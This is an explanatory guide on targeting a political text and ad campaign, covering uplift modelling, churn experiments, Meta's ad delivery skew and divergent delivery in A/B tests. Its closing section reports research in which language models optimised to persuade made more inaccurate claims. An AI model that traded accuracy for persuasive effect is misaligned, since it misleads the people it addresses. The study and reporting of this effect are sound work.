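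Contacting the least supportive segment happens to work in this example, but it isn't a reliable rule either. People's level of support doesn't determine how they will respond to a text, so the group needs evidence of how they respond.

### When contact drives people away

Some of the best evidence on this comes from companies trying to keep their customers. They often predict which ones are likely to leave, or "churn", and contact them with an offer.

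*The Perils of Proactive Churn Prevention Using Plan Recommendations* (Ascarza, Iyengar and Schleicher, 2016) tested a campaign of this kind with a South American mobile phone company. The company randomly assigned 64,147 customers to either a group that would be called or a control group. The callers recommended a more expensive monthly plan that would have lowered the customer's total bill, based on their past usage. Customers who accepted also got $15 of extra credit a month for three months. Over the next three months, 10.0% of the called group left the company, compared with 6.4% of the control group.

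The company could easily have missed this, as the figures for customers who accepted the offer show.

| Group | Customers | Left within three months |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10,058 | 6.4% |
| Called, accepted the offer | 828 | 5.9% |
| Called, did not accept | 53,261 | 10.1% |

The fair comparison is between the controls and everyone the company set out to call. On that basis, the campaign gained 828 acceptances and lost roughly 1,950 customers who would otherwise have stayed for the three months. An analyst who compared the controls with only the customers who accepted would have called the campaign a success, because people already thinking of leaving had less reason to accept. Only 1.5% of the called customers accepted, so that comparison leaves out almost everyone the campaign harmed. The clean-air group's support score similarly leaves out residents who never reply.

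Ascarza and colleagues suggest two reasons for the increase. The call may have made customers notice how much they were spending. Ascarza calls this "a wake-up call" in Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone*. It may also have disturbed their habit of staying put. Consistent with this, 8.2% of the customers who turned down the offer changed plans within the company anyway, compared with 6.5% of the controls, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for traits that predicted acceptance. They could not tell whether the customers who left went to a competitor. Irritation at being contacted seems a less likely cause, because another campaign by the same company offered cheaper handsets by text and produced no significant rise in departures. But that campaign reached different customers with a different offer, so it doesn't rule irritation out.

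The harm differed a good deal between customers. The researchers examined four groups of about 2,565 people each, defined by how much their spending varied from month to month and how far it exceeded their plan's allowance.

| Customers | Left, controls | Left, called | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable spending, small excess | 7.3% | 15.0% | +7.8 (1.9) |
| Variable spending, large excess | 6.8% | 14.3% | +7.5 (1.8) |
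| Steady spending, small excess | 8.8% | 8.1% | −0.7 (1.6) |
| Steady spending, large excess | 7.5% | 9.3% | +1.8 (1.6) |

In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Iyengar said that the campaign worked for many groups of customers. The table only weakly supports this. Only one group shows a lower rate of leaving among customers who were called, and the difference is less than half its standard error, so it could easily be chance. The evidence about which customers the company should not have called is much stronger. A canvassing experiment in Wisconsin (described in the section on measurement) suggests that political contact can backfire too.

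### Targeting by risk or by lift

In the phone company's data, customers with variable or falling usage were more likely to leave, and the call did the most harm among them. Contacting the customers at highest risk, as companies usually do, would therefore have concentrated calls where they did the most harm.

*Retention Futility* (Ascarza, 2018) tested that practice with data from two field experiments. In one, a North American membership organisation added a gift to its renewal letters for a random group of members. In the other, a mobile phone company in the Middle East texted a random group of customers an offer of extra credit. Ascarza used the results to estimate how much each kind of customer responded to the offer, which is called lift or uplift. She then compared choosing customers by their risk of leaving with choosing the same number by their lift.

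Choosing customers by lift reduced churn by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing them by risk, according to the prize committee quoted in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for Retention Futility*. In some instances, targeting the customers at highest risk increased churn. Grewal explains in *Ascarza’s “Retention Futility”* that the comparison came from simulations on the experimental data. Neither company ran the two policies side by side. Because the original offers were assigned at random, the data include treated and untreated people of every kind, which makes such simulations much more trustworthy than a comparison based on ordinary customer records.

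### Estimating uplift, and why the estimates are noisy

To estimate uplift, the clean-air group has to choose at random who in each segment gets a text. It would then survey both those who got one and those who didn't, and subtract the level of support among people who weren't texted from the level among those who were. Random assignment makes the two sets of people alike on average except for the text.

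The difficulty is that this takes a lot of data. Suppose the group obtains survey answers from 1,000 contacted and 1,000 uncontacted residents in each segment, or 6,000 answers in all. The standard error of the uplift in segment B is

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) ≈ 2.1 points.

The true uplift there is 4 points, so the estimate will be barely distinguishable from zero. Comparing segments is harder still. A and B differ by 3 points in uplift, and the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points, so there is about a 15% chance that A will look like the better target. But their levels of support differ by 40 points, which a survey of a hundred people would detect. A response score is therefore much easier to estimate than uplift, even though it is less useful for choosing whom to contact.

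*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) reports an experiment with more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York City. In 2017 and 2018, random groups of students received texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. The reminders raised the share who applied by the priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

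The researchers used a causal forest to find out which students the reminders helped most. This program repeatedly divides people into groups by their traits, looking for the groups that differ most in how contact affects them, and then averages over thousands of such divisions. The forest found real differences but exaggerated them. If it predicted that one kind of student would gain 10 points more than another, the true difference was typically between 5.5 and 8 points. This is the same regression towards the average that affects the winning script in a test of twenty.

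Athey and colleagues then asked how much of the total benefit the colleges could have kept in 2017 by sending reminders to only half the students. They built each rule for choosing students on one part of the data and tested it on another.

| Rule for choosing half the students | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|
| Least likely to apply without a reminder | Less than a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
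| Highest uplift according to the causal forest | 68% |
| Highest uplift according to a simple model | 75% |

Contacting the students who seemed to need a reminder most, those least likely to apply, did worse than choosing students at random. Athey and colleagues think this is probably because a weak prompt works best on people already close to acting. Students who were unlikely to apply were often unlikely to respond to a text, and the effects were smaller for those who had dropped out of college. The opposite rule, contacting the students most likely to apply, performed well, but the researchers could know that only after the experiment.

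### When a simple rule is safer

The simple model in the table did at least as well as the forest because it had far less to learn. It first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder, which is fairly easy, and then assumes that the reminder changes everyone's odds by the same factor:

log-odds of applying = α(x) + β × (1 if reminded, 0 if not).

Here α(x) is the student's starting point and β is a single number for the effect of the reminder. The same change in the odds produces different changes in percentage points, depending on the starting chance. Multiplying the odds by 1.28, for example, raises a 37% chance to 43%. It raises a 50% chance by about 6 points, but a 5% or 95% chance by only about 1 point. The model therefore favours people whose starting chance is near 50%.

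Using the simple model would be a mistake in the clean-air group's town. It assumes that contact moves everyone in the same direction, so if texts help on average, it will choose segment C, where support is 45%, and the group will lose supporters. The assumption was reasonable for the students, since Athey and colleagues found no evidence that reminders put any of them off, but it is much less safe for a persuasive message on a disputed subject. The simple model can also miss important differences when effects vary widely for reasons unrelated to the starting point. In the researchers' simulations, the forest did best when effects varied a lot, and the simple model did better by comparison when they halved the sample.

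A response score can sometimes select whom to contact as well as an uplift model can. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2021) compared the two on data from nearly 14 million users of the advertising company Criteo, which had shown an advertisement to a random 85% of them. The uplift model estimated the advertisement's effect on purchases and similar actions. The response model, trained only on users who had not seen the advertisement, predicted who would take such an action without seeing it. The response model selected users at least as well as the uplift model, with less than a sixth as much training data.

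Fernández-Loría and Provost's explanation is that an owner choosing whom to contact does not need to know the exact size of each effect. If a text is worth sending whenever it raises support by at least 1 point, it doesn't matter whether the model estimates segment B's uplift as 4 points or 12. A response score can therefore be good enough when people with high scores also tend to have high uplift, when outcomes are much easier to predict than effects, and when the owner only needs a ranking. They add that such scores have done badly where contact can do harm, as in customer retention.

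The clean-air group can't know beforehand whether the first of these conditions holds, but it can test a simple targeting rule, which usually takes much less data than training an uplift model to predict every person's response. The group could, for example, choose to text residents who have barely heard of the restriction, and randomly leave some of them alone. If the texted residents are no more supportive two weeks later than those left alone, the rule has failed, regardless of the response scores. The group should also text a random sample of the people the rule excludes, to find out whether they would have responded better.

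### How re-contacting high scorers narrows the audience

Targeting also shapes the data that the next model learns from. Suppose the group texts only segment A in its first month, and that B and C are the same size. An analyst then finds that 71% of contacted residents support the restriction, compared with 37.5% of uncontacted residents. Texting appears to have raised support by 33.5 points, but the true effect was 1 point, and the rest of the gap existed before anyone sent a text. A model trained on these records will recommend more contact with people like those in A, and the records contain no evidence of how texts would affect people in B.

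Random error makes the narrowing worse. In the earlier example, the agent's support scores average 50, and half of their variation is noise. A resident who scores 70 by luck gets another conversation, and her next score will probably be closer to the truth. The best estimate of true support for a resident who scores 30 is 40, but if the agent drops low scorers, nobody will correct the error.

If the agent keeps only the top half after each round, an audience of 20,000 falls to 2,500 after three rounds. The dashboard figures improve, as they did when the system dropped sceptics, while the group talks to fewer people, most of whom already agreed with it. A product that adds each exchange to a voter file and uses the file to build the next audience can easily create this loop without anyone deciding to. On social media, the platform's software then selects again from the people the group has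 chosen.

Fernández-Loría and Provost argue that such data can still be useful. Records from ordinary targeting are plentiful and cost little to collect, and their bias does not always change the decision. If advertisements work best on likely buyers, an advertiser who overestimates the effect on those buyers still contacts the right people. An unbiased model trained on a small experiment may make more mistakes because its estimates are noisy. In the clean-air group's town, however, the bias favours segment A, which gains much less from contact than B, and collecting more of the same records would only make the group more confident in the wrong choice.

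The group can fix this by keeping some contact random throughout the campaign. It might reserve a tenth of each month's texts for residents picked at random from the whole list, and send no texts to a random tenth of the high scorers. Some of the random texts will go to people in segment C and put them off, but the group will get a small, continuing set of comparisons that its targeting has not distorted.

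### What tailoring the message adds

So far the group has been deciding whether to text each resident. An AI agent can also choose what to say to each one, and vendors often present this as its main advantage. Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Otherwise, the group should send everyone the script that works best.

Evidence from chatbots gives little reason to invest heavily in personal data. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that personalisation added less to a chatbot's persuasive power than the way developers trained and prompted it. A well-matched message can still backfire, as the phone company's campaign did. Its recommendations suited each customer's past usage and would have saved the customer money if that usage had stayed the same.

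Tailoring also makes effects harder to estimate. With three scripts and three segments, the group has nine combinations to test, plus an uncontacted group in each segment. If it spreads the same 6,000 survey answers over these 12 cells, each has 500. Even if all three scripts worked equally well, the best-looking script in each segment would, by chance, appear to beat the average script by almost 2 points. The group would then see a different "best" script for each segment and might conclude that tailoring works.

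The group can avoid this problem by randomly giving half of a new set of residents the message its system has chosen for each of them, and the other half the single script that did best overall. The difference in results between the halves is what tailoring adds. If it is too small to detect, the group has little reason to collect the personal details that tailoring requires.

### Uplift on the wrong outcome

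Uplift measures the effect of contact on the outcome the owner chose, so a poorly chosen outcome produces poor targeting even when the estimates are perfect. Lemmens and Gupta (2020), in *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits*, show that this choice matters even in business. They rank customers by how much contacting them changes profit, after the cost of contact, because keeping some customers is worth much more than keeping others.

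The people a persuasion system can move most easily may be those least able to resist. The pre-ticked boxes of 2020 affected small and first-time donors most, so a model trained to find the highest uplift in donations would have learned to show the boxes to them, and its estimate of cause and effect would have been correct. Likewise, if the clean-air group defines success as a "yes" at the end of the chat, the largest uplift may be among frightened parents, or lonely residents who don't want to disappoint a friendly correspondent.

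Even the group's better measure, support after two weeks, can steer the agent away from people who need its messages. Some residents in segment C may withdraw their support because they have learned what the restriction will cost them. A system that maximises uplift in support will stop texting them, so they will learn the cost from a penalty notice instead. Similarly, in the student experiment, ranking by uplift would have moved reminders away from the students least likely to apply for aid, some of whom may have needed the money most. An owner that wants to reach such people has to give them extra weight in the outcome or reserve contacts for them.

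Before the agent uses any new ranking, someone in the group should compare the selected residents with the whole list by age, income and district, and read some of their conversations. If the selection were full of elderly people living alone, the group would have reason to pause and re-examine the outcome. The group should also estimate uplift on its second measure, residents' understanding of the cost. If texts raise support in a segment without raising that understanding, the agent may be winning those residents over by means other than informing them.

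## Handing delivery to an advertising platform

The clean-air group knows which residents it has texted. When it buys advertisements on Facebook or Instagram, it can describe an audience or upload a list of names, but the platform's delivery algorithm selects which members of that audience see the advertisements. A small budget won't reach everyone, so this selection can matter as much as the group's own. The algorithm relies heavily on predicted response, the kind of score that favoured segment A, where contact changed very few minds.

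### How the platform picks a viewer

The group supplies the advertisement, the audience, a budget and an objective. On Facebook, for example, the "Traffic" objective asks for the people most likely to click, and "Reach" asks for as many different people as possible. Each time a resident in that audience is about to see an advertisement, the platform holds an auction among all the advertisements aimed at her. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses to pick the winner:

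total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this resident will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score rates the advertisement, partly from how often people hide it. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta do the bidding, in which case Meta's software produces all three numbers and the advertiser sees none of them.

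Suppose Meta bids 50 cents per click for the group, and the quality score adds 0.1 cents. The software predicts a 2% chance of a click from a mother who cycles to school with her children, and a 0.5% chance from a man who drives an old van. The group's advertisement is therefore worth 1.1 cents in her auction and 0.35 cents in his. If a competing shoe advertisement is worth 0.8 cents in both auctions, the group reaches the cyclist but not the driver. The bid would have to be more than $1.40 per click to reach him, but only more than 35 cents to reach her.

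*On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) describes delivery as serving both the advertiser's stated goal and the platform's own aims, such as keeping users on the site for longer. Facebook has told advertisers that it subsidises relevant advertisements, which can therefore beat higher bids. This suits a shoe shop, which wants customers who are already interested, but the clean-air group wants to inform people who have barely heard of the restriction, and these people are less likely to click than those who signed its petition. Even if the group uses uplift to choose its audience, the algorithm will favour the people in it who are likely to click.

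The auction can skew delivery even when an advertisement appeals equally to everyone, because rival bids affect the price of reaching different people. If other advertisers pay more to reach young women, a careers advertisement meant for both sexes will win more of its auctions for men. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) cites Lambrecht and Tucker's 2019 study of science-career advertisements on the role of these economic forces.

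### What delivery did to political advertisements

In *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent about $13,700 on Facebook advertisements to find out who would receive them. They copied real advertisements for Bernie Sanders, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, and for Donald Trump, and added a neutral one encouraging people to vote. All three targeted the same registered voters in North Carolina, at the same time and with the same budget. Facebook doesn't tell advertisers which party its users support, but it reports their region. The researchers uploaded Democrats from one set of regions and Republicans from another, so they could infer a viewer's party from their region, and then repeated the test with the regions swapped.

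The neutral advertisement's audience was 47% Democratic, compared with about 69% for the Sanders advertisement and about 39% for the Trump advertisement. When the researchers uploaded lists of political donors instead, they found no significant difference, perhaps because Facebook had too little information about those people to predict their interests.

The software could have learned the skew from users' clicks, if Democrats had clicked more on Sanders. To rule this out, the researchers ran three advertisements that looked identical and sent everyone who clicked to the same voter registration page. Only Facebook's automatic page checker received different pages, which were Sanders's website, Trump's website and a neutral page. Delivery was still skewed. In one conservative audience, reaching the same number of people cost 1.5 times as much with the Sanders page as with the Trump page. In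 a liberal audience, the Trump page cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders page.

Those figures come from advertisements with no visible partisan content. When the researchers ran near-copies of real campaign advertisements for a week, reaching an audience cost two to four times as much for the candidate whose politics differed from the audience's as for his rival. The cost also rose as more of the audience saw the advertisement. Showing the Sanders advertisement to the first thousand liberals cost about $5, and showing it to the first thousand conservatives cost about $10. After 10,000 people in each audience had seen it, reaching another thousand cost about $15 for liberals and $37 for conservatives. A campaign that looks only at its average cost will underestimate the cost of reaching the people it has missed.

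Ali and colleagues could draw conclusions only about their own advertisements, and the skew tended to be smaller in larger audiences. Their modest budgets were fairly typical, and they cite a finding that 82% of political advertisements on Facebook cost less than $100. The same team's earlier study, which included job and housing advertisements, found skews by gender and race. By their summary of that line of research, the people who saw advertisements aimed at the same audience could be more than 95% women or less than 15%, depending only on the advertisements' content.

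These experiments are now seven years old, and Meta has changed its system since. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) covers far more advertisements but can't isolate the algorithm's effect as well. It analyses over 110,000 Facebook and Instagram advertisements from the 2024 European Parliament elections, none of which targeted users by gender. After adjustment for content, timing, competition, age targeting and country, the male share of the audience minus the female share was 6.2 points larger for populist parties than for others. This means the male share itself was about 3 points higher, at 57% instead of 54%.

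The average hides some large differences. In Sweden, 71% of the views of far-right advertisements came from men, while 56% of the views of far-left ones came from women. The algorithm may be predicting responses correctly, because populist parties in Europe do attract more male voters. But a party that wants to win over women would still have its advertisements shown mostly to men. However, the advertisements were not assigned at random, so a party could have produced the same pattern itself by uploading a mostly male list of supporters.

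### How much targeting the advertiser still controls

An advertiser could try to counter the skew by defining its audience more precisely, but Facebook has removed many of the tools for doing so. Sapiezynski and colleagues list restrictions introduced between 2017 and 2024. In January 2022, for example, the company withdrew targeting options that referred to political affiliation, religion, health and other sensitive topics. Many political advertisers switched to proxies. An interest in country music, for instance, can be a proxy for being white. In the five weeks before the 2022 US midterms, these advertisers used over 19,000 interests, behaviours and demographic traits, and spent millions of dollars on targeting interests with a strong partisan or racial skew.

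Removing options does not make delivery more even. Ali and colleagues point out that advertisers who choose a broad audience give the platform more influence over who sees their message. Automated settings give it even more. Meta can bid for the advertiser, spread the budget over the day and choose whether an advertisement appears on Facebook or Instagram. With a "lookalike" audience, it also finds people who resemble those on the advertiser's list, using a definition of similarity that it doesn't publish. An advertiser who uses all these tools supplies little more than a message, a list and a budget. If the clean-air group's list contained its petition signers, a lookalike audience would probably bring it more people like segment A.

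### Divergent delivery: when a test compares audiences as well as messages

The group might use the platform's own A/B test to choose between two advertisements. The platform randomly splits the audience in half, making each person eligible to see only one of the advertisements, and the delivery algorithm then chooses viewers within each half. Even though the halves are alike, the people who see each advertisement may differ, which is called *divergent delivery*. A difference in results can therefore come from the message, the viewers or both.

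Braun and Schwartz encountered it in 2018 while helping the City of Detroit recruit staff. They tested 14 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived within 20 miles of City Hall. Twelve covered every combination of three jobs, two headlines and two styles of appeal, and the other two promoted local charities. Over three weeks the advertisements reached 96,150 people, of whom 50.2% were women. Women made up 52.2% of the audience for the domestic violence officer advertisements and 47.4% of the audience for the patrol officer ones. The difference was larger between the two charity advertisements, where women made up 57.0% of the audience for a campaign against truancy and 50.8% of the audience for a youth athletics league.

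These gaps are modest, and if gender were the only difference, the researchers might have corrected for it by reweighting the results. But the algorithm also uses information the advertiser never sees. The city had hoped to apply what it learned to posters and job fairs, but the researchers report that they could not get useful results from the test.

They also use invented figures to show how a test can lead an advertiser to choose the worse message. The table applies their figures to the clean-air group. One advertisement explains the costs and benefits of the restriction, and the other shows a child with an inhaler. The table gives each effect as the number of additional supporters per 1,000 people reached.

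| | Plain explanation | Child with inhaler |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on parents | 31 | 29 |
| Effect on other residents | 12 | 8 |
| Share of viewers who are parents | 42% | 74% |
| Effect in the test results | 20 | 24 |

The plain advertisement works better on parents and on everyone else. Its overall result is

0.42 × 31 + 0.58 × 12 ≈ 20,

while the inhaler advertisement gets

0.74 × 29 + 0.26 × 8 ≈ 24.

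Parents respond more strongly to both advertisements, and the algorithm showed the inhaler advertisement to more of them. If parents had made up 57% of each advertisement's viewers, the plain one would have won by 23 to 20. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The group couldn't spot it, because the platform doesn't break the results down by the traits its algorithm uses.

Adding a no-ad holdout for each advertisement doesn't solve the problem. The holdouts would correctly measure a gain of 20 supporters per 1,000 viewers for the plain advertisement and 24 per 1,000 for the inhaler advertisement, but the two sets of viewers would still differ.

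Whether this matters depends on how the group will use the result. If it plans to run the winning message on the same platform with the same settings, the combined effect of message and delivery is roughly what it needs to know. The result could mislead the group if it puts that message in its text agent's script, because the agent will contact different people.

### How common the problem is

*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured the imbalance using Meta's internal data. Four of the five researchers work for Meta, one of them part-time. The researchers compared people's age, gender, activity and other traits, and 72 numbers Meta uses to summarise each user for advertising. For each trait, they divided the difference between the groups' averages by the trait's typical spread across people. A common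 threshold for a meaningful difference is 0.2.

They examined A/B tests and also lift tests, which compare people eligible to see a campaign with a random group who are not.

| Tests | Comparisons above 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 3,204 lift tests | 0.16% |
| All 181,890 A/B tests | 22% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, seeking conversions such as purchases | 14.4% |
| A/B tests with matching settings, seeking awareness | 5.07% |

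The 22% figure overstates the problem for someone comparing messages, because it includes tests in which the advertiser deliberately used different audiences or budgets. The last two rows cover tests with the same optimisation goal, audience, budget and bidding in both arms. Imbalance is lower when the aim is awareness, because the algorithm then selects less strongly for people likely to act.

Burtch and colleagues then kept only awareness tests that used one still image per advertisement and showed it about once to each person. Three of the original tests qualified, and none of their comparisons exceeded 0.2. Among 17 similar tests from a longer period, about 3% of the comparisons based on Meta's 72 numbers exceeded 0.2. The researchers conclude that careful settings can greatly reduce divergent delivery but can't guarantee that it won't happen. That seems fair, though 20 tests are a small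 basis for a general rule. The "Reach" objective is not a complete safeguard either, because Ali and colleagues found the price differences in experiments that used it.

Burtch and colleagues regard divergent delivery as an intentional feature that shows advertisers how a campaign will perform in ordinary use. But Meta's A/B tests count only outcomes that it can link to someone seeing an advertisement, and they have no control group that sees no advertisement. The tests can therefore favour an advertisement because it reached people who would have acted anyway, just as ranking by response score did. Burtch and colleagues measure how much the audiences differ. Braun and Schwartz prove that this difference can make the worse advertisement win, but neither study shows how often it does.

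### Meta's variance reduction system

In 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta for discrimination in the delivery of housing advertisements, and the two sides settled. Meta agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. "Variance" here means the gap between the people eligible to see an advertisement and the people who see it, measured separately for sex and estimated race:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

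If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but 40% of an advertisement's impressions (the times it is shown) go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. The same person can account for several impressions. Meta calculates the eligible shares from all the advertisements that members of the audience saw over the previous 30 days. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal codes. While an advertisement runs, the system repeatedly measures the variance and adjusts the bids to reduce it.

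The settlement requires a minimum share of housing advertisements to stay within each limit. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) checked Meta's results for May to August 2024.

| Limit on variance | Target, 300+ impressions | Reported | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
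| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and Guidehouse's own calculations matched the company's exactly. However, Meta pays Guidehouse for this work and supplied the totals it used, and Guidehouse ran no test advertisements. Imana and colleagues therefore tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, labelling one of each pair as housing so that Meta would apply the system to it. In the 18 pairs that measured race, variance was always above 10% without the system and always below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the advertisements that used the system, so the system's results may be somewhat worse than they look.

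With the system on, advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. In four of six pairs for a hair product, the advertisement reached fewer people in both of the groups compared, so the smaller gap didn't mean that anyone was better served. Meta has voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but it appeared much weaker for those. In a test of one advertisement with three audiences, Black users made up 43–44% of viewers when the researchers labelled it as housing, 55–60% when they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, and 60–65% without the system.

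Imana and colleagues also criticise the targets. Because the settlement counts impressions rather than people, showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The settlement also gives every advertisement equal weight, however many impressions it receives. The race target lets 19% of advertisements with over 1,000 impressions exceed the 10% limit. In a sample of US political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions, so a platform could meet a similar target without changing most of what people see. The researchers don't claim that Meta did this, but they recommend that the reviewer check for it.

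Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Meta built the system for housing, job and credit advertisements, so it does not correct the delivery of an advertisement about a vehicle restriction, and the group has to look for skew itself.

### Checks an advertiser can run

The clean-air group can begin by comparing the audience it intended to reach with the one it did. Suppose it wanted a cross-section of adults in town, of whom 30% are under 35, 35% are 35 to 54, and 35% are older. The platform reports that the people reached were 15%, 30% and 55%. Applying the variance formula to people instead of impressions gives

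½ × (15 + 5 + 20) = 20%.

A fifth of the people reached would have to come from different age groups to match the plan. To find out whether the message caused the mismatch, the group can do as Ali and colleagues did and run a neutral advertisement at the same time, with the same audience and budget. If the neutral advertisement also reaches mostly older people, the cause may be who uses the platform or what other advertisers are paying.

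In an A/B test, the group should compare the two sets of viewers by age and gender. Burtch and colleagues advise advertisers to treat any difference larger than 1.5 times its standard error as a warning. If two advertisements reach 5,000 people each, and women make up 52% of one audience and 54% of the other, the difference is about twice its standard error, so the group shouldn't attribute the result to the message alone. A smaller difference is reassuring, but the audiences may still differ in traits the platform doesn't report.

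The advertiser can run the same advertisement as separate campaigns for segments A, B and C, each with its own budget. This shows which segments cost more to reach and stops the algorithm from moving money meant for B to A. Imana and colleagues tested a budget-splitting approach on housing advertisements and found that it reached more people in every demographic group, at lower cost, than Meta's system did.

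An expensive segment may still be worth advertising to. In the earlier example, texts won four times as many supporters in segment B as in segment A. If advertisements had the same effects, B would be the better buy as long as it cost less than four times as much per person. The group should compare the cost of reaching the next thousand people in each segment, because the average cost includes the people the platform found first, who were cheaper to reach.

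The group can measure the effect of the advertisements with Meta's lift test, which includes a holdout of people who are not shown them. Meta runs the auction as usual for everyone, but when the campaign's advertisement wins for someone in the holdout, it shows the runner-up instead. The standard lift test measures actions such as website visits and purchases, but the group wants to measure informed support.

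It could instead use its own list of 20,000 residents, if those residents have agreed to their details being used this way. It would upload a random half, exclude the other half from the campaign, and survey a sample of both two weeks later. As with the phone company's calls, the comparison has to cover the whole uploaded half, not just the people who saw the advertisement. That makes the effect harder to detect. If 30% of the uploaded half saw the advertisement and it raised support among them by 4 points, the difference between the halves would be only 1.2 points.

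## What changed when models were trained to win over an audience

Whichever residents the clean-air group reaches, its text agent will write most of what they read. So far the group has only compared finished scripts, but a vendor might offer to train the model itself on past conversations, so that it favours whatever raised support. Researchers have trained models on several rewards of this kind, including changes in people's opinions, the choices of simulated customers and voters, and users' approval. The models usually got better at earning the reward. In most cases they also became less accurate or more manipulative, although nobody had asked for that. The size of the change and the quality of the evidence vary a lot.

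### Rewarding replies that change opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments with real people. Adults in the UK had text conversations with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these participants' average final rating and a control group's. The three studies had 76,977 participants, but this total counts many people more than once, and there were 42,357 individuals.

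The researchers tried two ways of training models to persuade. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learned to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first study. The other used a reward model, a second language model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. The researchers trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how the participant's opinion had changed. In later conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

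The reward-model method isn't strictly reinforcement learning, because it never changes the persuading model. It still favours whatever the reward model scores highly, and a vendor could copy it fairly easily. Any firm that rates each conversation for support already collects similar data.

Two of Meta's openly available Llama models moved opinion by 7.3 points on average without either method. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points. Imitating successful conversations added 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the smaller Llama model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

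The reward model added much less to the commercial models, 0.63 points on a base of 9.8. The researchers suggest these models write more consistent drafts, which gives the reward model less to choose from.

Instructions alone had a similar effect to training. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, while models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Deep canvassing, which Vector Political trained its agent to use, moved opinion less than the simple instruction did. The researchers point out that this result applies only to deep canvassing by these models, and the technique may work better when a person uses it.

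### More claims, and a smaller share of them accurate

The most persuasive methods also led models to make more checkable claims. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 of these claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that standard, 81% of claims were accurate, but the accurate share usually fell when persuasion rose.

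| What changed | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model added to Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Reward model added to commercial models, third study | +0.80 | −0.30 (not significant) |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

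The largest change in the table came from OpenAI's own training of GPT-4o between the two dates. Outsiders don't know what that training involved, and it may have had nothing to do with persuasion. A campaign that moves its text agent to a newer version of the same model could therefore make the agent more persuasive and less accurate without intending either change.

The instruction to focus on facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. For GPT-4.5, another OpenAI model, the share fell from 70% to 56% in the second study and from 82% to 72% in the third. GPT-4.5's accuracy with this instruction differed by 16 points between the two studies, which is a good reason to compare accuracy only within a study.

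These percentages do not show how many accurate and inaccurate claims each participant read. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to concentrate on facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. If the figures were 25 and 10, participants read roughly 15 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims in the first case, and 8 accurate and 2 inaccurate ones in the second. With the instruction, they read about twice as many accurate claims and four or five times as many inaccurate ones. Whether that left them better informed depends on which claims they remembered.

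The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining everything that worked. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations likely to be most persuasive, based on features such as the language model, the training and the instructions. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average across all conversations was 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

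The findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones, according to *How do AI models persuade?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that helped run the experiments. One possible explanation for the false claims, from David Rand, is that a model making more and more claims runs out of accurate ones.

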